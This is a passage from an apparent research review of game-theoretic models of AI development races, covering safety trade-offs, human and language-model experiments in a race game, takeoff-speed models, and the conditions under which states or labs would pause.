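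Mistakes in either direction can do harm. Han describes simulations in which others punish every unsafe developer by slowing it down, which also slows them somewhat. Where the gain from speed outweighs the risk, this punishment suppresses development that would have benefited the group. He prefers voluntary but binding agreements, under which developers choose whether to commit to safety and face penalties only if they break that commitment. The regulator then needs less information, because developers decide whether a commitment is worthwhile.

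### Unequal networks of competitors

In the original model, every developer is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers in networks, where each competes with and imitates only its neighbours. It leaves out the conditionally safe strategy and compares races of 100 and 1,000,000 rounds.

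A regular grid, in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, changes the results very little. Scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many connections and most developers have few, reduce but don't eliminate unsafe work over much of the dilemma zone in short races. In long races, they increase risk-taking where it benefits the developers, so policymakers have less reason to promote it, but they sometimes also increase it where safety would benefit the developers more.

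The benefit depends on hubs competing in more races and therefore earning more than other developers. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, the results are nearly the same as without a network.

They also fix some developers permanently on safe work, starting with the hubs, the developers with the most connections. In the dilemma zone of a short race, fixing the hubs on safe work sharply reduces unsafe work among everyone else. In a long race, fixing only the largest hub, one developer in a population of 1,000, is usually enough to make the entire population work safely, even when developers would earn more by taking risks. It is less clear that this would apply to the few companies at the frontier of AI, since it depends on a large population in which developers copy their most successful neighbours.

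### People in a short race

Two experiments from 2026 put players into a version of this game. Both kept the race length and prize size fixed, so they show how players behave in a short race but cannot test whether they behave differently in a long one.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each person acting as a company. They played the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* borrows, with steps of 1 and 1.5 and a random end after nine rounds on average. They earned the round payoffs of the basic model, from 0.6 to 2.4. The company in front at the end won 100, or each company won 50 if they were level. The prize was thus worth about 11 per round, compared with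 a shared revenue of 4.

Only a company that won or tied could suffer a disaster, and it then lost all its earnings. The probability of disaster was the fraction of the company's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Two companies that always played safe could expect to earn 59 each, while two that never did could expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety was therefore better whenever the maximum risk exceeded about 13 percent. That threshold was well below the 33 percent in the original short race, mainly because this race did not end any sooner when both companies played unsafe.

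From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had committed to comparing the two higher levels, and they found no significant difference between them. They added the 10 percent group later, and its rate was significantly higher than that of either other group in direct comparisons. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand by a choice among gambles, did not predict how they played.

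Theory predicts a much sharper response to risk than real participants showed. Fernández Domingos and Han model the game with the three original strategies and a fourth, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival. When players strongly favour copying successful strategies, this model predicts unsafe play 99 percent of the time at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 98 percent at 60 percent, and 2 percent at 90 percent, according to *Humans Are More Diverse*. The sudden drop comes from the rule that losers face no disaster. A company that starts safely and then matches an unsafe rival stays half a step behind, so it keeps its earnings while the rival risks disaster. The model fits the participants best when success has little influence on what players copy and random changes of strategy are common.

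Unconditional safety is never an equilibrium in the four-strategy game, because a rival can play unsafe once, stay half a step in front, and win. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, one unsafe choice carries a 10 percent chance of disaster. In a 100-round race it would carry less than 1 percent, so a longer race would lower the expected loss from that choice if the prize stayed the same.

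The rival's previous move was the best predictor of a participant's choice. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move as after a safe one. Participants who chose unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often in later rounds.

The finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, a player one step ahead had about a quarter lower odds of making an unsafe choice, and a player who was behind had correspondingly higher odds. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice. After making an unsafe move themselves, leaders were estimated to be somewhat more likely than players who were behind to be unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis in advance, and they caution against reading it as cause and effect.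 The finding does fit the idea that a developer who is behind has more reason to gamble, as Stafford and his co-authors argued about the weaker of two states.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* gives the same two-player game to seven language models and records 60 sequences of play for each. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. Humans averaged 56 percent, but individuals varied widely in how they played, whereas most of the models kept to a few patterns.

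The models also differed in how they responded to risk. GPT-5-nano played unsafely 12 to 15 percent of the time at every risk level. Gemini 3 Flash went from 100 percent at the lowest level to 54 percent at the highest. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the sharp switch that theory predicts, playing unsafely almost always at the lowest level and almost never at the highest.

A sentence in the prompt about the company's attitude to risk affected the models much more than measured risk attitudes affected people. Changing the description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most daring raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. These results are therefore better evidence of how models follow a description than of how an AI company would behave.

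The models' rate of unsafe work did not rise steadily with the number of players, although the theory predicts that it should. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83 and 87 percent. This is not a strong test, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and the payoffs and prompts also changed with the number of players.

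The same races give mixed evidence on whether falling behind leads to unsafe play. When the prompt did not describe the company's executive, GPT-5-nano played unsafely 33 percent of the time in last place and 20 percent in first. When the prompt described a daring executive, the figures were 50 percent in last place and 63 percent in first. Unsafe moves put a company in front, so many of the leaders in these races were already playing unsafely. A company's position can therefore result from its earlier risk-taking as well as influence its next choice.

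## The speed of capability gains

In the races described in the previous section, a round of work brings as much progress at the start as at the end. But if AI systems increasingly do the research that produces their successors, progress speeds up during the race, and a three-month lead can amount to many times more progress near the end than at the start.

### Pace, acceleration and time saved

"Speed" can mean the pace of progress, the acceleration of that pace, or the time a developer saves by cutting precautions. Suppose that two developers follow the same path three months apart and that capability rises by 1 point a month. The leader is then 3 points ahead. If the pace doubles for both, the gap grows to 6 points and stays there. If the leader instead skips two months of testing, its lead grows to five months, or 5 points at the original pace, and also stays there. But if progress keeps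 accelerating until both developers gain 10 points a month, the gap grows to 30 points, even though the follower is still only three months behind.

A fixed lead in months becomes a growing lead in capability only if progress accelerates, and even then it depends on the scale used to measure capability. If capability doubles every year, the leader's advantage in points keeps growing, but the ratio between leader and follower stays the same. Whether developers should care about this growing advantage depends on what each point brings, such as revenue, research output or danger.

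### A model of the takeoff period

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan links capability to both research output and danger. The model covers the takeoff period, from automated machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top experts in every field.

It starts with computing power, or compute, which doubles every six months whatever a lab does:

K(t) = K₀ · 2^(t/6), with t in months.

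Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. It grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε,

where x is the share of its compute that a lab gives to capability research. The exponent ε is 0.5, so a lab with four times the research compute advances only twice as fast. The term φ(F) is the productivity of research when a model of capability F helps with it. It rises tenfold over the takeoff period, in proportion to 10^F.

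At full speed, a lab puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety, and customers use the rest. The takeoff period then lasts 18 months, and the first half of the progress takes about 15 of them. Progress is about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start, because better models speed it up by a factor of 10 and more compute by a factor of 2.8.

| Month | Leader's capability | Gap to a rival three months behind |
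|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

A three-month lead is twelve times as large on the index at the end of the takeoff period as at the start. The index has no natural unit, but the lead's effect on research speed also grows. With equal compute, a leader at month 3 does research about 1.1 times as fast as a rival just entering the takeoff period, while a leader at month 18 does it 3.2 times as fast as a rival at month 15.

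*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) separates the capability gap from the *calendar lag*, the time since the leader had the follower's current capability. The follower in that paper starts with a lag of six months, which is a gap of only 0.058 when the leader enters the takeoff period. If the follower were still six months behind when the leader finished that period, the gap would be 0.71. A follower that learns from the leader would close part of that gap.

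### Safety knowledge and hazard

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, at the rate

dS/dt = σ · y(s), where y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 · √(s/0.05).

Here s is the share of compute that goes to safety, and σ is 0.086 a month. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns.

The hazard rate is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S).

The first term in the brackets is the state hazard and the second is the step hazard. Both h and k rise with capability, and knowledge reduces both hazards. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by e^(−1.03), about 0.36.

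If H is the hazard accumulated over the whole takeoff period, the chance of disaster is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39 and the chance is 75 percent. Three quarters of H accumulates during the second half of the rise in the capability index, which takes about three months. The chance of disaster is therefore about 29 percent over the first 15 months and, if none has happened by then, about 65 percent over the last three.

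These equations also show what a lab could gain by dropping its precautions. If it moved its entire safety share into capability research, it would finish only about two weeks sooner. Its safety knowledge would grow half as fast, and the chance of disaster on such a path would rise from 75 to about 94 percent. Two weeks may seem too little to be tempting, but when this lab finished, a rival that had kept its precautions would have covered only 85 percent of the index. (Labs in the paper's race cannot make this choice, because Gan fixes the safety share.)

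### The value of a month

Gan defines the value of a month as the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. In symbols,

V(x) = H′(x)/τ(x),

where H′(x) is the hazard added by a small increase in the research share and τ(x) is the number of months it saves, both per unit of x.

For example, halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays the end of the takeoff period from 18 to 22.1 months. The delay is short because compute keeps growing in the meantime. Cumulative hazard falls from 1.39 to 1.08, or by about 0.075 for each month of delay, and the chance of disaster falls from 75 to 66 percent. The first small slowdown from full speed reduces cumulative hazard slightly more, by 0.083 per month of delay. At that rate, one month of delay lowers the chance of disaster from 75 to about 73 percent.

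The figure combines two opposing effects. Delay gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each capability level, which removes nearly 11 percent a month, but it also prolongs exposure to each dangerous model, which adds back 2.6 percent. If safety researchers learned nothing during the delay, only the added exposure would remain, and a month of delay would have negative value. Amodei attached the same condition to his argument for an extra year or two.

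Racing labs offset part of the benefit of faster safety learning by speeding up. If safety knowledge grows 25 percent faster and the labs keep the same pace, the risk falls from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent in response, so the risk falls only to 66 percent.

### Which inputs are judgements

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example, not from measurements. The example is by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027". Gan also takes from it the number of leading companies, three, and a 40 percent chance of disaster if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan uses the 40 percent to set the speed of safety learning, assuming that a twelve-month pause at the start would reduce risk by as much as that regulation.

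Other inputs are Gan's own assumptions, including the tenfold rise in research productivity, the growth of compute and the concentration of hazard late in the takeoff period. The value of a month is especially sensitive to the overall level of danger. At full speed, lowering the assumed chance of disaster from 75 to 25 percent reduces the value from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month.

Forecasts of how long the takeoff period will last also vary widely. Gan reports that forecasts from the AI Futures Project's own model have medians between 9 and 18 months, but 90th percentiles between 3.6 and 15.5 years.

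### Shorter and longer takeoffs

In an appendix, Gan repeats the calculations for full-speed takeoff periods of 9 to 36 months. The labs' behaviour depends partly on *contest sensitivity*, how strongly a month's head start raises a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. For the results below, Gan fixes contest sensitivity at its value in the 18-month case. The "common rule" is a single research share for all labs, chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

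| Full-speed takeoff (months) | Research share that racing labs choose | Takeoff when they race (months) | Chance of disaster when they race | Chance of disaster under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 95% | 7.0 | 77% | 10% |
| 12 | 95% | 9.4 | 79% | 8% |
| 18 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% | 6% |
| 24 | 37% | 26.0 | 70% | 5% |
| 36 | 33% | 39.2 | 66% | 4% |

In Gan's model, labs race harder when the takeoff period is short. With takeoffs of 9 and 12 months, they put every chip into capability research except the 5 percent set aside for safety. This happens because Gan keeps the chance of disaster at full speed at 75 percent in every case, so a shorter takeoff concentrates the same risk in fewer months. The downside of spending longer at each capability level then rises from 2.6 percent a month in the 18-month case to 6.4 percent in the 9-month case. The benefit of extra safety knowledge barely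 changes, so a month of delay is worth less and labs have less reason to slow down.

In the main calculation, Gan assumes that racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into research and solves for the contest sensitivity that would make them choose that share. For an 18-month takeoff, the sensitivity is 0.075 a month, which means that each month of head start raises a lab's odds against a rival by about 8 percent. The appendix shows that for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, no sensitivity makes labs settle at exactly 50 percent. Labs would still race in these cases, since the table shows them racing as hard as they can.

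In the 9-month case, a research share of 50 percent is not an equilibrium, because the lab would do better with a share on either side of it. For 50 percent to be an equilibrium, the value of a month must rise with the research share, so that each month saved adds more danger as the lab goes faster. In this case the value peaks at a share of 16 percent and then falls. A lab at 50 percent that speeds up a little finds caution worth even less than before, so it keeps speeding up until it reaches the limit. A lab that slows down a little finds caution worth more, and does better still by slowing almost to a stop.

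The length of the takeoff matters much more for early leads than for late ones. By the same equations, the first three months at full speed cover 0.12 of the index in a 9-month takeoff but only 0.01 in a 36-month takeoff, while the last three months cover 0.66 and 0.42 respectively. A three-month lead near the end is therefore a large lead in capability even in a slow takeoff.

### Evidence that progress is accelerating

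Benchmark scores have clearly been rising faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In data up to December 2025, the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The size of the increase is uncertain, with a 90 percent interval from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The analysis compared a line whose slope changes once only with a straight line, and not with a smooth exponential curve, which is closer to what one would expect if AI gradually speeds up its own development.

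Later data look more like a single step up in pace. Using scores available on 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record score had risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The earlier kind of model had improved by 6 points a year. In those data, no model released after Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had set a new record. On these figures, a three-month lead grew from 1.5 points to 3.5 and then stayed at that size.

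But a one-point gain on the index may now matter more than it used to. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models choose experiments in AI research. On eight tasks, each model designed experiments and drew conclusions while a second model, the same throughout, wrote and ran the code, with up to 40 hours on a single graphics processor. The benchmark compares the computing time a model needs to reach a given score with the time the best human expert on that task needs. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

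This efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. A developer three months ahead of its rival would therefore have been about 1.2 times as efficient on the earlier trend, and would be twice as efficient on the later one. Efficiency used to double with every 15.7-point rise in the Epoch index and now doubles with every 4.6-point rise. Capability can thus rise linearly on one scale while the ability that matters most for acceleration grows at an increasing rate.

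Evidence from inside one company led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts in November 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculated that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4 percent in the most aggressive version of their model. They now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, the end of Gan's takeoff period, will arrive before 2028.

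The estimate behind this revision is imprecise. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end AI's contribution could be no more than 1.3 times. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors. Their forecasts cannot independently confirm Gan's 18 months, because that number came from the same group.

The group's forecasts have also changed a lot within a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was about 65 percent as fast as in their scenario, and they later raised this figure to about 75 percent. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland,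 Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave only slightly shorter timelines. By November, the group estimated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

### The case for bottlenecks

Automating AI research may not speed it up much. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that AI is progressing rapidly towards doing AI research by itself, but think it less clear how much this would speed up capability gains. Experiments would still take chips and time. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, each step up in capability requires multiplying the amount of compute. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect AI to speed up research, but they also expected training compute and the human workforce to grow more slowly.

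The efficiency that TasteVal measures would ease this bottleneck, since a researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer chips. But TasteVal's experiments also provide the best evidence for sceptics. The quality of the models' final results, ignoring compute, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration, while the time they take to reach familiar results has improved much faster.

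Jaffe and Sherburn also found no newly invented components in 540 of the models' official submissions. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so this may reflect the tasks more than the models. The tasks are also small and quick to score, unlike much frontier research. When they withheld the scoring rule on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, but the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks.

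In Gan's equations, a severe bottleneck would mean research productivity rises much less than tenfold. If productivity did not rise at all and the takeoff period still lasted 18 months, a three-month lead would equal 0.10 of the period's progress at the start and 0.25 at the end. If compute also stopped growing, the lead would equal 0.17 throughout. A leader considering three months of testing near the finish would risk losing a sixth to a quarter of that progress, instead of half.

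## Winner-take-all prizes and prizes that can be shared or won back

How much a leader minds losing that progress depends on how much worse it is to come second. Race models often assume that the winner takes all, a phrase that combines three separate claims: the first to arrive gets the whole prize (exclusivity), it keeps the prize for good (permanence), and the others end up worse off than if nobody had won (harm).

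### Exclusivity, permanence and harm

Each claim can hold without the other two. When a city hires one company to run all its buses for five years, the winner gets the whole contract but has to bid again when it ends, and the losing bidders are no worse off than before. A café on the best corner of a new district may have more customers than its neighbours for as long as the district exists, but the neighbours also make a living. A phone maker with a better camera takes customers from a rival until the rival copies the camera a year later. The rival has lost sales, but the phone maker never had the whole market and did not keep its advantage.

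How much a developer gains by finishing first depends heavily on how long the prize lasts. At a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, a profit of 1 unit a month is worth 400 units today if it lasts forever and about 12 if it lasts a year. A prize that a rival wins back after a year is therefore worth only about 3 percent as much as a permanent one.

The 2013 model combines all three claims into one measure, enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same measure and say it might be high either because states are already enemies or because the technology could shift power so far that coming second is dangerous. They expect even bitter rivals to cut few corners in a race to build a new fighter jet, because the loser's position would barely change.

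### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

In most investment decisions, uncertainty is a reason to wait, since a firm that waits learns more and may avoid an expensive mistake. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the race to AGI removes this reason, because a state that waits loses the prize and is still exposed to the winner's mistakes.

In Tan's model, two states can each deploy AGI at a cost I. With probability q the system is safe and produces a value G, of which the state that came second gets a share f. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state D. The expected payoffs are

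leader: (1 − f)qG − (1 − q)D − I

follower: fqG − (1 − q)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − q)D, is the same in both lines, so it disappears when a state subtracts one from the other. Leading is better than following whenever

G > I / [(1 − 2f)q],

however large D is.

Suppose that the winner takes everything (f = 0), deployment costs 10, the system has an even chance of being safe, and a catastrophe costs each state 200. Leading is better than following if AGI is worth more than 20, but the leader expects to gain from deploying only if AGI is worth more than 220. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region, where a state deploys even though it expects a loss. If AGI is worth 100, the leader expects −60 and the follower −100, the same predicament as in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors. Doubling the cost of catastrophe changes these payoffs to −160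 and −200. The leader is still 40 better off than the follower, and the suicide region now extends from 20 to 420.

In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that does not strike first can expect to survive. Waiting is then worth about 0, and with the same numbers a first strike is worthwhile only if its value exceeds 220, a threshold that rises if war would be more destructive.

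A larger potential catastrophe can speed up the AGI race if each state thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. A state that gives its own system a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 50 percent expects leading to reduce the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. With D at 200, this adds 20 to the value of leading. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless governments responded by changing the payoffs, and that the disaster might speed up the race by convincing each side that the other is dangerous.

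The argument depends on comparing leading with following, but those are the right alternatives only if somebody is about to deploy. If both states wait, each gets 0. In the example with AGI worth 100, deploying alone brings −60, so neither state wants to deploy first if it trusts the other to wait. The size of the catastrophe now matters, because if D were 50 instead of 200, deploying alone would bring 15 and mutual waiting would no longer be an equilibrium. The suicide region is therefore a problem of trust, in which both racing and waiting can be equilibria.

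Tan acknowledges another model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which cooperation is stable when the harm from misalignment would exceed the first mover's gain. In that model, states decide before the race starts, whereas Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. Tan also leaves the value of waiting to future research. The paper includes a random process for the value of AGI over time, but its thresholds come from comparing payoffs at a single moment. Tan shows that the catastrophe cancels out of this comparison if a state that waits becomes the follower, but does not show that waiting must have that result.

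### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two states can each pause or race, and a state that races and wins has a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and the loser of a race that ends safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. W is 1 when the winner takes all and 0 when both states benefit equally. Each state loses C in a catastrophe.

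If both states make the same choice, the one ahead wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ measures uncertainty about the technology. Racing against a state that pauses multiplies the racer's odds by e^(0.15/σ). With σ at 0.1, this factor is about 4.5, so one of two level states can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent by racing alone.

Suppose that two level states have W = 1. If both pause, each expects 0.5. A state that races alone expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than 0.5 if C is above about 1.6. In general, a state whose chance of winning is P when both make the same choice should answer a pause with a pause if

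C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))(1 − P) − 1,

and should pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)(1 − P) − 1.

For two level states, these formulas give the following costs of catastrophe.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Pause if the rival pauses, when C is above | Pause even if the rival races, when C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
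| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

If C lies between the two values in a row, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria. Sharing the benefits lowers both values. Greater uncertainty also lowers them, because it makes sprinting less likely to win the race.

If one state would win 95 percent of the time when both states make the same choice, that state pauses whatever its rival does, even if C is 0. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the weaker state still races against it unless C is at least 3.9.

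In this model, the risk of catastrophe does not cancel out when a state compares racing with pausing, because the state's own choice changes that risk. If two evenly matched states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. It falls to about 12 percent if one pauses, because the careful state sometimes wins, and to 0 if both pause. Pausing can therefore be the better choice even with a winner-take-all prize. In Tan's comparison, a state that waits leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. The two papers thus differ more over whether one state's restraint reduces the risk than over the size of the prize.

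The word "pause" makes this result sound stronger than it is. When both states pause in the model, one of them still builds superintelligence safely and collects the prize. The result would be different if a pause meant that nobody built it and a state that broke the pause was sure to win. With W at 1, breaking the pause would then bring 0.85 − 0.15C, so the pause would hold only if C were above about 5.7.

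Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see the harm from a catastrophe as high, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern but doesn't measure C relative to the value of winning. They also note that the states in their model choose only once. In a longer game, they would expect a state to pause only until it valued getting ahead of its rival more than further safety work.

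### How far a small advantage decides the race

The uncertainty σ is the inverse of m, the measure of decisiveness that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to an m of 10. A simple case shows how much m matters. Take two states that are level, know it, and have full enmity. If one lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, which is worth mεs/4. It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now has a less safe system, at a cost of ε/2. The gain equals the cost when

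s = 2/m, or 1 if that is smaller.

When m is 2, both states take full precautions. Safety falls to 0.4 when m is 5 and to 0.04 when m is 50. The 2013 model is the limit in which m is infinite and evenly matched teams take no precautions. Two evenly matched rivals with full enmity can therefore still be careful if luck has enough influence on who wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that if capabilities are private, or unknown even to the states themselves, greater decisiveness always increases the danger unless the danger is zero. For public capabilities, the paper proves only that the danger is greater at the highest decisiveness than at the lowest.

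They also suggest that decisiveness rises as a technology matures, citing the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it could finish a bomb. It then greatly increased funding and later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. This history fits the theory but does not isolate the effect of decisiveness, because the United States had also entered the war by 1942, which made losing the race worse.

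The model keeps m constant, but in the takeoff period described in the previous section, a three-month lead amounts to a much larger capability gap at the end than at the start. If capability decides who wins, each month of lead would matter more towards the end, when the systems are also most dangerous.

### A prize that depends on months of head start

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* measures the advantage directly in months. Three labs each choose a constant share of compute for capability research throughout the takeoff period, and those that finish earlier have better odds of winning a commercial prize. If lab n finishes at time T_n, it wins with probability

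p_n = e^(−κT_n) / (e^(−κT_1) + … + e^(−κT_N)),

where N is the number of labs and κ is contest sensitivity. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a given rival by e^κ. At κ = 0.075, the value in the 18-month case, a year's head start makes them 2.5 times as good. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. If κ is 0, the prize is a lottery, and if κ is very large, the first to arrive is almost certain to win.

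One lab gets the entire prize, but every lab also has a business that it keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is worth 3, each business is worth 1, so the winner ends up with 4 of the total value of 6 and each of the two losers with 1. No lab can win the prize back later, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the prize and every lab's business.

A lab accepts one more month of delay if V, the value of a month, exceeds a threshold that depends on who makes the decision and what else is at stake.

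If a common rule makes all labs finish a month later, their odds of winning stay the same. Their only loss comes from receiving everything a month later, which reduces its value by the discount rate r, or 0.25 percent. The delay is worthwhile for them if its benefit exceeds r.

If each lab decides for itself but a lottery awards the prize, one lab's delay removes only its own part of the hazard, V/N. The lab still bears the full loss r from the delay, so it accepts the delay only if V/N is at least r. V must therefore be at least Nr, or 0.75 percent with three labs.

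In a race, a lab that delays also becomes less likely to win. Starting from one third, a month's delay reduces its chance by κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N), or 1.7 percentage points. With a prize of 3, this costs it 0.05. The lab expects 2 in total, made up of a one-third chance of the prize and its own business, so it loses 2.5 percent of that. In general, this loss is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the total value, here 0.5. The lab now accepts the delay only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing hurdle,

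V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

which is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month.

A racing lab therefore accepts a month of delay only if the delay removes at least 33 times as much hazard as the industry as a whole would require. As labs slow down, each further month removes less hazard, and they stop slowing when another month would remove only that minimum.

| How labs choose their pace | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute for research | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
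|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Separately, with no contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Race with κ halved | 4.5 | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Race | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Race with κ doubled | 15.8 | 95% | 15 | 81% |

Halving κ means that a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds by 1.6 instead of 2.5. This modest change in the market adds almost a year to the takeoff period and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 26 percentage points. Doubling κ has a much smaller effect because labs reach the limit of 95 percent.

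A takeoff period of 69 months involves far more delay than the extra year or two that Amodei argued for. If a common rule may delay the finish by at most twelve months, the best such rule limits research to 7.7 percent of compute. The takeoff period then lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent.

The hurdle also rises with the number of labs, from 5.0 percent a month for two to 10.6 percent for four with the same prize and contest sensitivity. Two labs race for nearly 28 months with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while four race as hard as they can.

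### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Apart from the discount rate, a racing lab hurries because it wants the prize and because it counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. Gan asks how much each of these two reasons contributes to the gap between a 75 percent chance of catastrophe under racing and a 6 percent chance under a common rule.

Removing the contest while labs still neglect the hazard to others lowers the chance of catastrophe to 12 percent, so the contest appears to explain 63 of the 69 points, or about 91 percent. If each lab instead first takes full account of the hazard it adds while the contest remains, the hurdle falls to 2.75 percent a month and the chance of catastrophe to 33 percent. Removing the contest then lowers the chance from 33 to 6 percent, which is 27 of the 69 points, or about 39 percent.

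The two answers differ because the two causes multiply each other, so neither 91 nor 39 percent is the correct share. A lab that counts a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including its better odds of winning. Gan also reports the average over both orders, 65 percent, but a regulator can't use it to predict what would happen if it removed only one cause.

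These results also depend on the assumed level of danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20 percent when he removes it second. The average is 44 percent, so at this lower risk, neglect of the shared hazard matters more than the contest.

Gan fits κ to an assumed research share of 50 percent, not to market data. The model therefore shows what the contest would have to be like if labs raced this fast, but not whether they do. This assumption also determines only the product of κ and the prize share π, so a contest twice as sensitive with half the prize share would fit equally well.

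Fitting the contest sensitivity κ to a research share of 25 percent gives 0.061, and fitting it to 75 percent gives 0.082, so a small difference in κ separates a moderate race from a very fast one. Predicting the speed of a real race from this model would require a quite precise estimate of how much a month's head start is worth to a lab.

The labs in this contest also cannot change strategy when a rival pulls ahead, and they earn nothing from customers before the takeoff period ends. Earlier revenue could make falling behind less damaging, but it could also reward labs for releasing better models sooner.

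### Sharing the prize

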